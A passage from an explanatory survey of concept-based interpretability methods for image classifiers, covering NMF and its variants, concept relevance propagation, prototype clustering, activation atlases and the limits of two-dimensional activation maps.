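| Share of coefficients that are zero | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Instability | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
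| Difference between the original and rebuilt activations as a group | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Distance from a rebuilt activation to the nearest real one | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Lower is better except in the second row, where more zeros mean that each activation needs fewer concepts to describe it. The researchers measured instability by matching the concepts from different subsets of the images and checking how much their vectors differed in direction.

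A theorem guarantees that no other set of *k* vectors can have a lower reconstruction error than PCA's. On all three networks, NMF's error was only slightly higher than PCA's, and its concepts were much more stable. On EfficientNetV2, for example, PCA had an error of 0.60 and an instability of 0.41, while NMF had an error of 0.63 and an instability of 0.17. K-means was the most stable on every network but had the highest error.

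Fel and colleagues concluded that NMF is the best compromise. The first three rows support this well. The last two are weaker evidence, since NMF and k-means are tied on both for ResNet50. Even the best reconstruction was far from complete, with an error of 0.54, about half the size of the activations. None of the five measures tests whether people understand the concepts. Fel and colleagues also showed concepts from a sparse autoencoder but did not include the autoencoder in the comparison.

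They repeated the measurements at four depths of ResNet50, and the results were generally best at the last layer. This may be compatible with CRAFT's reason for returning to earlier layers, though the two seem to conflict. If the network merges patterns towards its output, a few vectors will describe the late activations well, but some of those vectors will each represent several patterns.

### The limits of NMF

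NMF requires non-negative activations. Many image networks meet this requirement because they replace negative values with zero, but many layers in transformers, the architecture behind most language models and many recent image models, do not. Mikriukov and colleagues set negative activations to zero before running NMF, which makes the method usable but discards any information in the negative values.

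Finding the best factorization is also hard. Finding the best coefficients for a fixed dictionary is a convex problem, so a search can't get stuck in a false minimum. The same is true of finding the best dictionary for fixed coefficients. Finding both together is not a convex problem, and computing the exact answer is impractical for large problems. Programs therefore alternate between the two, reducing the error at each step until they can't improve further. The result may depend on the starting point. The process is fast, though, and took Collins and colleagues less than a millisecond per image for five concepts.

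The researcher has to choose the number of concepts, and in NMF this choice affects every vector. PCA can add a sixth component without changing the first five, but NMF recomputes the whole dictionary, so a concept that looked clear with five vectors may split or blend with another with six. The useful number of concepts also has an upper limit. With as many concepts as channels, NMF can reach zero error by returning each channel as its own concept, which brings back the polysemantic units the search was meant to avoid. ICE and CRAFT partly avoid this limit by factorizing one class at a time, so their combined dictionaries can contain more concepts than the layer has channels.

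Accuracy on a task gives some guidance on how many concepts to use. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, replaced the last part of a network with a classifier that uses only NMF concepts. They set the number of concepts in proportion to the number of classes and used 3,000 for ImageNet. The new classifier was right 79.0% of the time, compared with 80.9% for the original network, and it used only about 21 concepts per image. But accuracy kept rising with more concepts, so this test favours large dictionaries and doesn't show how many concepts are enough.

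NMF also treats all errors as equally important, whatever their effect on the output. With the "dog" weights from earlier, an error of 1 in channel 1 changes the class score by 1, while the same error in channel 2 does not change it. A factorization can therefore reconstruct the activations fairly well and still change the network's predictions. *FACE* (2025) adds a term to the NMF objective that penalises reconstructions that change these predictions.

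### Allowing negative values

Semi-NMF keeps the coefficients non-negative but allows negative values in the concept vectors, so it works on any activations, including negative ones. Each concept is still either absent or present to some degree, but concepts can now cancel each other within a channel. If one vector has a 2 in a channel and another has a −2, the channel can be zero even when both concepts are present.

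*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) uses ordinary NMF for ResNets and semi-NMF for vision transformers. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) applies semi-NMF to language models to find groups of neurons that work together. The optimization problem is still non-convex, and the paper's algorithm alternates between computing the concept vectors with a direct formula and making small adjustments to the coefficients that keep them non-negative.

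Convex NMF instead requires each concept vector to be a weighted average of real activations. This also works with negative values, and it keeps the method from producing vectors unlike anything the network produces. But a concept must then appear nearly on its own somewhere in the data. If every patch of fur also contained grass, no average of those patches would give pure fur. Convex NMF is not a convex problem either, and the "convex" in its name refers to the weighted averages.

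### Refining singular vectors by clustering

*Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues, 2023) starts from singular value decomposition (SVD) instead. SVD is closely related to PCA, so it accepts negative activations and has no false minima, but its vectors tend to mix several patterns. The researchers used clustering to separate these patterns.

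Their method finds the singular vectors of a layer's activations and ranks them by their effect on the output instead of by variance. For each image, it multiplies the activation's coefficient along a vector by the slope of the class score in that direction. A vector ranks highly for a class if this product is unusually large compared with its value for other classes.

Next, the method takes the images with the highest coefficients along a top-ranked vector and groups their activations with k-means, using a distance threshold to set the number of groups. It drops any group that is too small, for example one with fewer than five images. The average activation of each remaining group becomes a concept vector.

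On Inception-V3, the top vector for police vans responded to both vehicle parts and dog paws. Clustering split it into one vector for the markings on police vehicles and another for dog fur. The top vectors for zebras and bubbles each already represented a single pattern.

The method begins by assuming that concepts are perpendicular, but the refined vectors don't have to be. The police van result suggests that dropping the assumption was right. It also raises a problem, because the method ranks vectors before splitting them. The mixed vector was important for police vans, but this doesn't show that dog fur is. To find out, one would have to score the two new vectors separately.

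### Factorization and clustering in recent work

NMF is still used for image classifiers. *Conceptualizing Uncertainty* (Roberts et al., 2025) follows CRAFT in applying NMF to image patches and ranking the concepts with Sobol indices, but uses this method to explain how uncertain a model is.

*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) tests both k-means and sparse autoencoders on transformers. For k-means, it uses 1,000 clusters for the vectors that represent individual parts of the input and 50 for the vectors that summarise whole inputs. It chose these numbers using an elbow curve, which shows where adding more clusters stops reducing the error by much. With 1,000 clusters, common combinations of concepts can have their own centres, so restricting each vector to one cluster is less damaging than it was with ACE's 25.

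*MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding known concepts in activations, includes a method that combines clustering with factorization. The method, a mixture of factor analyzers, divides activation space into regions, each with a centre μ and a few directions L. It approximates an activation in a region as μ + L*q*, where *q* contains the coefficients. K-means would approximate every activation in the region by μ alone. Because the coefficients can be negative, the individual directions may be as hard to interpret as PCA's. *MAxBench* avoids this difficulty by treating each region, with its centre and directions, as one concept.

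## How can a prediction be traced through one concept at a time?

Concept relevance propagation (CRP) works backwards through the network from a single prediction. It shows how much of the output came through each unit and which parts of the input that unit relied on. In its basic form, it treats every channel as a concept, so it needs no clustering or factorization. It extends an older method that gives only one heatmap for the whole prediction.

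### Passing the score back to the input

Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015. LRP divides the score for one class among the neurons in the layer below, in proportion to how much each contributed. Those neurons divide their shares in the same way, layer by layer, down to the pixels. The share that arrives at a neuron or pixel is its relevance.

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, and two hidden units:

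h₁ = x₁ + x₂ = 3

h₂ = x₂ = 2

output = h₁ + 2h₂ = 7

h₁ contributed 3 to the output of 7 and h₂ contributed 2 × 2 = 4, so these are their relevances. x₁ contributed 1 to h₁ and x₂ contributed 2, so LRP passes those amounts of h₁'s relevance back to them. It passes all of h₂'s relevance to x₂. In total, x₁ receives 1 and x₂ receives 2 + 4 = 6.

In general, neuron *j* passes this amount to neuron *i* in the layer below:

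Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the activation of *i* times the weight that connects it to *j*, zⱼ is the sum of these products over all neurons that feed *j*, and Rⱼ is the relevance of *j*. If the connecting weight is negative, the relevance of *i* can be negative too, meaning that *i* counted against the class.

The total is 7 at every layer of the example. This property, called conservation, holds only approximately in real networks. *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes that some relevance is lost to biases (the constants that neurons add to their sums) and to a small number that programs add to zⱼ to avoid dividing by zero.

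### One heatmap for each unit

An ordinary LRP heatmap would show that x₂ matters six times as much as x₁, but not that most of its relevance came through h₂. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, recovered this information by choosing a unit and setting the relevance of all other units in its layer to zero before continuing backwards. This is CRP, and it gives the following maps for the example:

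| Relevance passes through | Total | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ only | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| h₂ only | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 7 | 1 | 6 |

The maps for the two units add up to the full map. In an image network, the researcher chooses a whole channel instead of a single neuron. The researcher can also choose several channels. If they are in different layers, CRP keeps only the relevance that passes through a chosen channel in each of those layers.

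In a photograph of a dog, the fur channel had more total relevance than the eye channel. The ordinary heatmap was still brightest at the eye, because the eye channel's relevance fell on far fewer pixels. Someone looking only at that heatmap would probably have concluded that the eye mattered more.

CRP can also distinguish between units that respond to the same thing but affect a prediction differently. Achtibat and colleagues found a group of channels in VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, that all responded to buttons and keys. When the network classified a remote control, the channels for round buttons had positive relevance and a channel for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For a laptop, the signs were almost reversed. Clustering these channels by their activations would have merged them into one "button" concept.

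But a single unit usually explains only a small part of a prediction. For one photograph of a tabby cat, the most relevant channel in the chosen layer accounted for 5.8% of the relevance. In a network that classifies heartbeats, a channel that matched a known sign of an abnormal beat accounted for 4.4%. So a few clear heatmaps can make a decision look simpler than it was.

### Choosing examples by how much a unit was used

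A heatmap shows where the network used a unit, but a person still has to work out what the unit represents. People usually do this by looking at the images that activate it most strongly. Achtibat and colleagues proposed relevance maximization, which instead picks the images in which the unit was most relevant to the prediction.

The two choices can differ because a strong activation may have no effect on later layers. Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes a₁ − a₂ and replaces negative results with zero. An image with a₁ = 10 and a₂ = 12 activates both units strongly, but the neuron outputs zero and passes no relevance back. An image with a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 1 activates them much less, but the neuron outputs 2, so a₁ receives positive relevance. Relevance maximization would pick the second image for the first unit, even though that image activates the unit less.

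Channel 350 in one layer of VGG-16 illustrates the difference between activation and relevance. Of the ten classes that activated it most on average, eight were vehicles and the other two were bananas and artichokes. The three classes for which it had the most relevance were alligators, limousines and crocodiles. In the top alligator photograph, it was the second most relevant channel in its layer, with 5.1% of the relevance. In the ambulance photograph that activated it most, it ranked 27th, with 0.8%. The channel seems to respond to coarse textures, among other things, and the network uses this mainly for reptile skin.

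Relevance maximization also depends less than activation maximization on how one combines a channel's values across positions. For a channel that the network uses to recognise ties, ranking images by the highest activation at any position gave photographs of ties, but ranking them by the sum of activations gave images of round shapes and the colour orange. Ranking by relevance gave ties with either the maximum or the sum.

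Relevance maximization can miss responses that don't affect predictions in the available photographs but might matter for new ones. Achtibat and colleagues recommend looking at both the examples with high relevance and those with strong activations. For another channel, the examples with strong activations seemed to show thin white lines, such as whiskers and spider webs, while those with high relevance seemed to show written characters. These characters were watermarks on photographs of safes, whistles, mops and several other classes. The network also used the channel for real whiskers and webs, so removing it could harm those predictions.

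### Following a concept through layers and across the image

One can also choose a unit and record how its relevance divides among the units in the layer below. Repeating this gives a graph of how the network builds a concept from simpler ones in a particular image. In a photograph of a bee-eater (a bird), a channel that the researchers named "animal on branch" drew on channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers. Each unit needs its own backward pass, because otherwise the relevance of different sub-concepts mixes in lower layers.

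*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) describes such paths in terms borrowed from probability. In the two-unit example, x₂ has a relevance of 6, of which 4 comes through h₂. By analogy with conditional probability, the relevance of h₂ given x₂ is 4/6, or two thirds. Unlike probability, relevance can be negative, so one path's share can exceed 100% if another path cancels part of its relevance.

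The concept atlas summarises many heatmaps in one picture. (Its inventors took the idea from activation atlases, which map a network's activations over many images.) It takes these steps:

1. Divide the photograph into superpixels.
2. Compute a CRP heatmap for each channel in a chosen layer.
3. Add up each channel's relevance within each superpixel.
4. Colour each superpixel according to its most relevant channel, and add dots in the colour of the second.

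In an atlas for a northern flicker, a type of woodpecker, the channels for "red spot" and "black eyes" covered the head, while two channels for dots covered most of the upper body. The "red spot" channel also ranked second in the tail, which has a red stripe that a person might overlook.

The superpixels affect only the display, whereas in ACE they limit which concepts the method can find. The atlas shows only two channels per region, so a concept with moderate relevance everywhere could matter a great deal overall and never appear.

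### Can people use these explanations?

Achtibat and colleagues tested whether CRP helps people notice that a network relies on an irrelevant clue. They trained two versions of VGG-16. For the first, every training image had a black border, so the border carried no information about the class. For the second, only images from 30 classes had the border, so the network could use it as a clue.

The researchers recruited non-specialists through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They randomly assigned 25 people to each of five kinds of explanation: CRP with example images, LRP, and three other heatmap methods, Grad-CAM, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Participants saw explanations for images with the border and had to say whether the border had affected the prediction.

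With CRP, people were right 89.1% of the time when the border had an effect and 72.6% of the time when it did not. Grad-CAM came second, with 74.9% and 52.6%. People using Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing, with 53.7% and 49.7%, although they were the most confident in their answers. CRP's users rated their explanations the least clear, perhaps because they had more information to take in.

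The differences are large, but the test was easier than most real uses because the participants knew what to look for. CRP was also the only method shown with example images, so the study can't separate the effect of the heatmaps from that of the examples. The researchers say they chose 25 people per group so that the differences would be statistically significant. This is reasonable if they estimated the number beforehand, but it would weaken the result if they chose it after seeing the data.

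### Clustering predictions by the concepts they use

Looking at hundreds of units for every image takes a lot of work. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) reduced this work by finding the typical ways a network recognises each class. Its method, Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), computes the relevance of every unit in a layer for each training image of a class. This gives one vector per image, with one entry per unit.

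PCX then fits several overlapping Gaussian distributions to these vectors. The centre of each distribution is a prototype, a typical combination of concepts. A prototype for flamingos standing in water, for example, includes feathers, red colour and water. PCX can compare a new prediction with the nearest prototype by subtracting one vector from the other. For one flamingo photograph, water was more relevant to the prediction, and red less relevant, than in the prototype.

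PCX's clustering is similar to ACE's, except that PCX groups whole predictions by which concepts the network used. Relevances were better suited to this grouping than activations. The researchers tested whether prototypes could assign new images to the right one of eight related animal classes. On ResNet-18, the score was 66.5 with LRP relevances and 41.6 with average activations.

The prototypes also showed problems in ImageNet. The main concept for the "carton" class was a watermark. Another group of carton photographs contained cats, which the network used as evidence for cartons. Other prototypes pointed to wrong labels, such as tigers labeled "tiger cat".

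Because the distributions describe normal behaviour, PCX can flag unusual inputs. For networks trained on birds, it detected unrelated images better than three dedicated methods. On ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a small collection of everyday images, one of those methods was slightly better on average. PCX also becomes unreliable when a class has few images, and the user has to choose the number of prototypes.

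### Detection, sequences and transformers

L-CRP, which several of CRP's inventors published in 2023, extends CRP to networks that outline or locate objects. It starts relevance from the score for one outline or one detected object instead of a class score for the whole image. Fraunhofer HHI's *Concept Relevance Propagation*, a summary from the inventors' institute, reports that L-CRP found concepts focused on the background instead of the object. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) applies CRP to the same types of network.

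The method can also be applied to data other than images. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) uses CRP on a network that predicts scores for different cell types from a sequence of genetic bases. CRP shows which bases contributed to a particular cell type's score through each filter.

Transformers are harder to trace because they multiply numbers that both depend on the input. An attention layer combines vectors from different parts of the input, using weights that it also computes from the input. Suppose an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4 to give 2. Multiplying each number by the slope of the result with respect to that number gives both a relevance of 2. The total relevance is then 4, twice the result it should add up to.

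*Playing the network backward* describes two ways to handle attention. Some methods treat the attention weights as fixed and pass all the relevance to the values. This preserves the total relevance but can't show why the network attended to one part of the input rather than another. AttnLRP, another method from CRP's inventors (2024), also passes relevance back through the calculation of the weights.

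*ConEx* (2026) combines concepts with LRP more simply, by multiplying a map of where a concept is present by the ordinary LRP map for the class. The result highlights places where both are high but, unlike CRP, does not trace relevance through the concept. If two concepts occupy the same pixels, they get similar maps even when the network uses one as evidence for the class and the other as evidence against it, as with the button channels. ConEx measures a concept's importance separately, by removing the concept's regions and checking how far the class probability falls.

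### What if a unit has several meanings?

The main objection to CRP is that channels are often polysemantic. Channel 350 responds to both cars and coarse textures, so its heatmap shows where the network used the channel but not which of the two patterns activated it. A concept may also be spread over several channels. Lee and colleagues note that using single neurons makes attribution easy to calculate but can be too simple for this reason.

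Choosing several channels at once helps with the second problem. Selecting example images for one class at a time can help with the first, but only if the patterns belong to different classes. For example, it can separate a channel's role in recognising alligators from its role in recognising limousines.

PURE, which Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues proposed in 2024, separates the patterns by computing, for each example image, how the channel's relevance divides among the units in the layer below. It then groups images whose relevance divides in similar ways. Cars and reptile skin probably depend on different units in that layer, so their images should form separate clusters, each of which can serve as a concept. PURE can't separate two patterns that rely on the same lower-level units.

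The alternative is to replace the channels with directions. As *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* points out, one can rewrite the activation as a weighted sum of concept vectors and compute the relevance of each. In the two-unit example, the hidden activation is (3, 2). With the concept vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0), it becomes

(3, 2) = 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, 0)

The output weights are (1, 2), so the first concept contributes 2 × 3 = 6 and the second contributes 1 × 1 = 1. The coefficients here are h₂ and h₁ − h₂, which equal x₂ and x₁, so the heatmaps are (0, 6) and (1, 0). They still add up to (1, 6).

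These maps are simpler than the ones for h₁ and h₂ because each concept now depends on a single input. But both pairs conserve the total, so we can't tell from conservation which pair the network "really" uses. The method that finds the dictionary has to determine that.

*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) uses relevance to choose the directions. Its method looks for groups of perpendicular directions that separate the relevance into distinct parts, whereas PCA chooses directions without using their effect on the output. But a layer can't have more perpendicular directions than dimensions, so with superposition some concepts would not get their own direction.

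A dictionary from NMF or a sparse autoencoder does not have this restriction, but part of the score then comes from the reconstruction error instead of a concept, as in ICE. That part could be substantial with NMF errors as large as those Fel and colleagues measured. Dreyer and colleagues used individual neurons in PCX partly to avoid this problem. CRAFT's implicit differentiation is an alternative to CRP for factorized concepts.

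### The choice of propagation rule

LRP is a family of rules, the most basic of which divides relevance in proportion to contributions. The flat rule instead divides a neuron's relevance equally among the inputs connected to it. If the two-unit network uses this rule in its first layer, h₁ passes 1.5 to each input and h₂ still passes 4 to x₂. The full map changes from (1, 6) to (1.5, 5.5), but the total is still 7.

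In this case, the relevances of h₁ and h₂ stay the same because the flat rule applies only below them. A different rule above them could also change the ranking of the concepts. The common z⁺ rule counts only positive contributions. If a neuron computes a₁ − a₂, this rule gives all its relevance to a₁ and none to a₂, so the explanation omits a₂'s negative contribution.

Researchers combine rules because the basic one tends to produce noisy heatmaps in deep networks. Achtibat and colleagues used the flat rule in the first layer, z⁺ in the other convolutional layers, and a version of the basic rule, called the ε-rule, in the final layers. For PCX, Dreyer and colleagues compared a similar combination with the ε-rule alone and chose the ε-rule. Their results for EfficientNet-B0 on 20 ImageNet classes show how much the choice matters:

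| Source of the scores | Effect of removing top concepts | Stability | Assigning images to classes | Detecting outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, ε-rule | 7.4 | 96.1 | 71.3 | 82.8 |
| LRP, combined rules | 7.5 | 99.0 | 50.2 | 68.2 |
| Input × gradient | 6.7 | 84.1 | 50.8 | 72.9 |
| Average activation | 5.9 | 92.8 | 36.1 | 60.2 |

Higher is better in every column. The two versions of LRP are almost equal in the first column, a deletion test, but the ε-rule is much better at separating classes and the combination is more stable. Input × gradient is a simpler method that multiplies each activation by the slope of the output. On the other two networks in the study, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, input × gradient performed almost exactly as well as the ε-rule, so LRP's advantage over simpler methods depends on the network.

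*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) recommends justifying the choice of rule for each layer. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) gives this choice a clearer mathematical form. Its method starts from a reference for how relevance should flow backwards and finds the closest flow that conserves total relevance. The researcher still has to choose the reference, and different references can give different heatmaps for the same concept.

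## What do maps of a network's activation space show?

CRP explains one prediction at a time. To get an overview of what a whole layer represents, researchers draw maps that place similar activations, images or neurons close together. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) introduced a well-known example, the activation atlas.

### Building an activation atlas

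The researchers made their atlases for InceptionV1 in four steps:

1. Run one million random ImageNet training images through the network and record the activation at one random position in each. This gives a million vectors, each with up to several hundred numbers. (They found that 100,000 vectors were often enough.)
2. Reduce each vector to two coordinates with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep neighbouring activations next to each other on the page.
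3. Lay a grid over the page and average the original activations in each cell.
4. Generate an image that would produce each average.

The last step uses feature visualization, which creates a synthetic image to show what a neuron or a direction in activation space responds to. It starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to strengthen the response.

The usual way to visualize a vector *v* is to synthesize an image whose activation *h* has the largest possible dot product *h* · *v*. However, a long activation can have a large dot product even if it points in a rather different direction from *v*. If *v* is (1, 0), the activation (3, 4) scores 3, while (2, 0) scores only 2 even though it points in the same direction as *v*. Carter and colleagues therefore multiplied the dot product by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, or by a power of that cosine. Multiplying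 by the cosine itself changes the scores to 1.8 and 2, so (2, 0) now scores higher.

Each cell also has a class label. To choose it, the researchers multiplied each activation by the gradient of each class score, as in input × gradient, then averaged the results within the cell and picked the class with the highest average. In early layers these labels mean little, because a texture has no consistent effect on the output.

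### What the atlases contain

In the atlas of a middle layer, one corner contains animal heads. Below it are fur, then legs and feet on various surfaces, then bare ground, which gradually turns into beaches and water. The opposite side contains text and people. Very few ImageNet classes are for people, but people appear in many of the photographs, and the cells that show them support classes such as "hammer", "bow tie" and "basketball". A researcher who looked only at the list of classes could easily have missed this region.

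Atlases of different layers suggest how patterns combine. In the middle layer, sand and water have separate cells that both support "sandbar". In the last layer, a single cell seems to show sand and water together.

To study one class, Carter and colleagues faded out the cells that contribute little to it. For "fireboat", a fairly late layer still had separate regions for windows, cranes and water. The windows supported "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat", so the network can't separate these classes by windows alone. The surroundings help tell them apart, since fireboats usually have water around them and streetcars have buildings.

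Researchers can also make a new atlas from only the activations that matter to one class, but what it shows depends on how they select those activations. If they keep only the activations that support "snorkel" more than any other class, the atlas leaves out the fish, which mainly support other classes. The fish appear if they keep every activation that contributes strongly to "snorkel".

### Pasting objects into photographs

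The most useful maps compare two classes that are easy to confuse. The horizontal axis shows how much more an activation supports one class than the other, and the vertical axis groups similar activations. In the map comparing "grey whale" and "great white shark", Carter and colleagues noticed a pattern on the shark side that resembled the red stitching on a baseball. They thought the network might be using the same pattern to recognize a shark's teeth and pink mouth.

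They tested this by pasting a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale. A small baseball changed the top prediction to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". They also noticed that a pattern for steam locomotives supported "scuba diver" over "snorkel", apparently because air tanks look like parts of a locomotive. Noodles supported "wok" over "frying pan" less strongly, and pasting them into a photograph of a frying pan had less effect.

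The researchers then tried ten pasted images on 1,000 training photographs of the class in question. The prediction changed to the intended class in about two in five photographs, and in about half when they chose the best corner and size for the pasted image. They also compared these results with patches of random noise, to check that the pasted images were not merely covering up the animal or object in the photograph.

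The experiment is much stronger evidence than the atlas alone because it changes the input and measures what happens, while the atlas only estimates a pattern's effect from slopes. The experiment also tests the specific prediction that the network will make a particular mistake.

But a baseball activates many patterns besides the one on the map, so the test doesn't prove that this pattern caused the change. Carter and colleagues also chose which classes to compare, used only one network, and say that many comparisons don't reveal a patch that works. The experiment supports the attribution scores and the researchers' reading of the icons, but it doesn't test whether the distances on an ordinary atlas are meaningful.

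### Grouping images by the concepts that mattered

Fel and colleagues' strategic cluster graph shows each image as a point, coloured by its most important concept. To make the graph, they find concepts with NMF at the last hidden layer, score how important each concept was to the prediction for each image, and use UMAP to arrange the images by these scores.

This can give a very different map from one based on activations. Recall the example in which fur was (2, 0, 1) and grass was (0, 3, 1), and one unit of fur added 2.5 to the "dog" score while one unit of grass added 0.5. Consider three images:

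| Image | Activation | Contributions to "dog" (fur, grass) |
|---|---|---|
| A: some fur, much grass | (2, 6, 3) | 2.5, 1 |
| B: some fur, no grass | (2, 0, 1) | 2.5, 0 |
| C: much fur, no grass | (6, 0, 3) | 7.5, 0 |

B's activations are closer to C's (a distance of 4.5) than to A's (6.3), but its contributions are much closer to A's (1) than to C's (5) because grass hardly affects the decision.

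For the "lemon" class, the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the images. The other concepts were the shape of a lemon wedge, green objects hanging on a tree, and a pile of round, yellow objects. The network correctly classified only 40% of the images in which the pile was the most important concept. The graph also helped explain why the network mistook other things for lemons. It misclassified an orange because of its peel and a cathedral roof because of its wedge shape.

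The 90% figure counts only the top concept in each image, so a concept that ranked a close second in every image would score zero. Since peel is the top concept in 90% of the images, the 40% figure comes from at most a tenth of them. The network does badly on these images, but the pile concept may not be the cause, because photographs of piles may be harder to classify.

### Maps of classes and neurons

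*Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) maps the classes of InceptionV1 using ImageNet's 1.2 million images. For each image, it records the channels with the strongest activations. It then counts how often each channel is recorded for each class and places classes with similar counts near each other.

For each class, Summit also draws a graph of the most common channels and the strongest influences between them. The graph for the tench, a kind of fish, included a channel for hands holding fish, which drew on channels for scales, people and fish. This is probably because people often pose with a fish they have caught. It's unclear whether the network would still recognise a tench without the hands, as with the jerseys that ACE found for basketball.

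NeuroCartography, another interactive system, groups neurons in the same layer that respond to the same images. Huang and colleagues explain that the system treats each set of images as a concept and lets developers follow how concepts change from layer to layer.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) maps a network's neurons using a second network, a version of CLIP, which represents images and text in the same space. SemanticLens takes about 30 images that strongly activate a neuron and uses CRP to crop them to the relevant part. It then runs the crops through CLIP and averages the results to get the neuron's position in CLIP's space. UMAP can turn these positions into a flat map.

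Because CLIP also handles text, a user can type "watermark" and find the neurons closest to that word. As with labelled testing, the user has to think of the concept first. But the user can also inspect the neurons that match none of their words. In ResNet50v2, trained on ImageNet, Dreyer and colleagues inspected the unmatched neurons relevant to "ox" and found some for Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which often appear in ox photographs.

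They checked these findings by generating images without oxen. When the generated image showed only a person, a palm tree or a cart, a real ox photograph got a higher "ox" score more than 98% of the time. When it showed all three, this fell to 91%, and "ox" was among the network's top five predictions for over half of the generated images. So the background affects the prediction, but real oxen still usually score higher.

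The researchers also examined a VGG-16 network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. It relied on irrelevant clues such as reddish skin, plasters and rulers. They linked 40 of the 512 neurons in one layer to these clues, but removing those neurons reduced the problem only slightly. Adding a red tint still lowered accuracy on images without melanoma by more than 20%, probably because other neurons also detected the clues. Retraining the network on images with artificially added clues worked much better.

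In principle, SemanticLens could also map the features of a sparse autoencoder, since one can collect example images for them too, but Dreyer and colleagues tested it only on neurons and left sparse autoencoders for future work. Such a map would place two features close together if CLIP represents their example images similarly. Zebra stripes and the stripes of a fish might therefore be neighbours even if the network uses them for different purposes. One could instead map the features by their concept vectors, which would place two features close together if the network stores them along similar directions.

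### Self-organizing maps

A self-organizing map is a grid in which every cell has its own vector. For each activation in the training data, the algorithm finds the cell with the most similar vector and moves that vector towards the activation. It also moves the vectors of nearby cells, but by less, so similar activations end up in the same part of the grid.

d'Aquin (2023), in *Finding Concept Representations in Neural Networks with Self-Organizing Maps*, applied this to a network that reads a painter's biography and predicts whether a major museum has any of their work. The network was right 72.6% of the time. He trained a 15 by 15 map for each layer and counted how many painters landed in each cell. Painters with and without museum work had clearly different maps in the last hidden layer but not in the earlier ones, as one would expect if the network gradually separates them.

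D'Aquin then made maps for narrower groups. French painters seemed to concentrate in one corner of the last layer's map. Making the grid requires no labels, but this step requires knowing which painters are French. There were only 151 French painters and 225 cells, so their map would look patchy even if the network's activations were unrelated to nationality. D'Aquin's preferred measure, relative entropy, compares a group's distribution over the cells with everyone's. It also tends to be higher for small groups by chance, so one should compare the French painters' score with the scores of random groups of 151 painters.

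### Are distances on the map meaningful?

Flattening a space with hundreds of dimensions always distorts it. Suppose a layer represents four concepts with perpendicular vectors of length 1. Every pair of vectors is then √2 apart. On a flat page, at most three points can be equally far from each other, so any map of the four concepts shows some pairs closer together than others.

UMAP and t-SNE, a similar algorithm, are designed mainly to preserve which points are neighbours. They also adjust to how densely the points are packed, so a tight cluster and a loose one can take up the same area. Carter and colleagues warn that the map can depend heavily on the settings and may differ between the two algorithms. They traced a path on one atlas from water to beaches to rocky cliffs, but say they don't know what this path looks like in the original space.

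One therefore shouldn't read much into the size of a region, the gap between two regions, or their relative positions. Neighbouring points may be similar, but this should be checked by measuring the distance between their original vectors. Two atlases also can't be compared by position, because the same pattern can appear in a different place on each.

This problem does not affect numbers that researchers calculate without the map. The lemon percentages would be the same if UMAP had placed the images at random. The horizontal axis in the whale and shark comparison is also unaffected because it shows attribution directly.

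Huang and colleagues stopped using a projected point cloud for their map of 1,211 concepts because the points overlapped and the clusters were hard to tell apart. They gave each concept its own hexagonal tile and marked the clusters with dark borders. This makes the map easier to use, but because the tiles are evenly spaced, users have to identify clusters by the borders instead of the distances.

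### Averages that match no input

A cell's average may not resemble any of the activations in it. If a cell contains one patch of pure fur, (2, 0, 1), and one of pure grass, (0, 3, 1), the average is (1, 1.5, 1). This points in the same direction as (2, 3, 2), the activation of a patch that contains both. Feature visualization would optimize toward the same image in both cases, so a reader can't tell from the icon whether the cell's patches each contain both fur and grass, or whether some are pure fur and others pure grass.

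The "sandbar" cell in the last layer is ambiguous in this way. The network may have combined sand and water into one pattern, which is plausible because activations in late layers depend on larger parts of the image. But the cell could instead contain some activations for sand and others for water. To find out, one would need to look at the individual activations and the photographs they came from.

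Smaller cells reduce the problem, and some of the atlases use a finer grid as the user zooms in. Carter and colleagues also tried k-means, whose centres are closer to real activations, but they found the resulting images harder to interpret. An icon is still a useful guess about what a cell contains, especially if the cell's activations are all similar to their average.

SemanticLens has the same problem with polysemantic neurons. If a neuron responds to cats and cars, its average position may be near neither. Dreyer and colleagues address this by splitting each neuron's example images into two groups and measuring how different the groups are. A neuron with two very different groups should have two positions on the map. The strategic cluster graph avoids this averaging because each point is a single image.

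### Can feature visualizations mislead?

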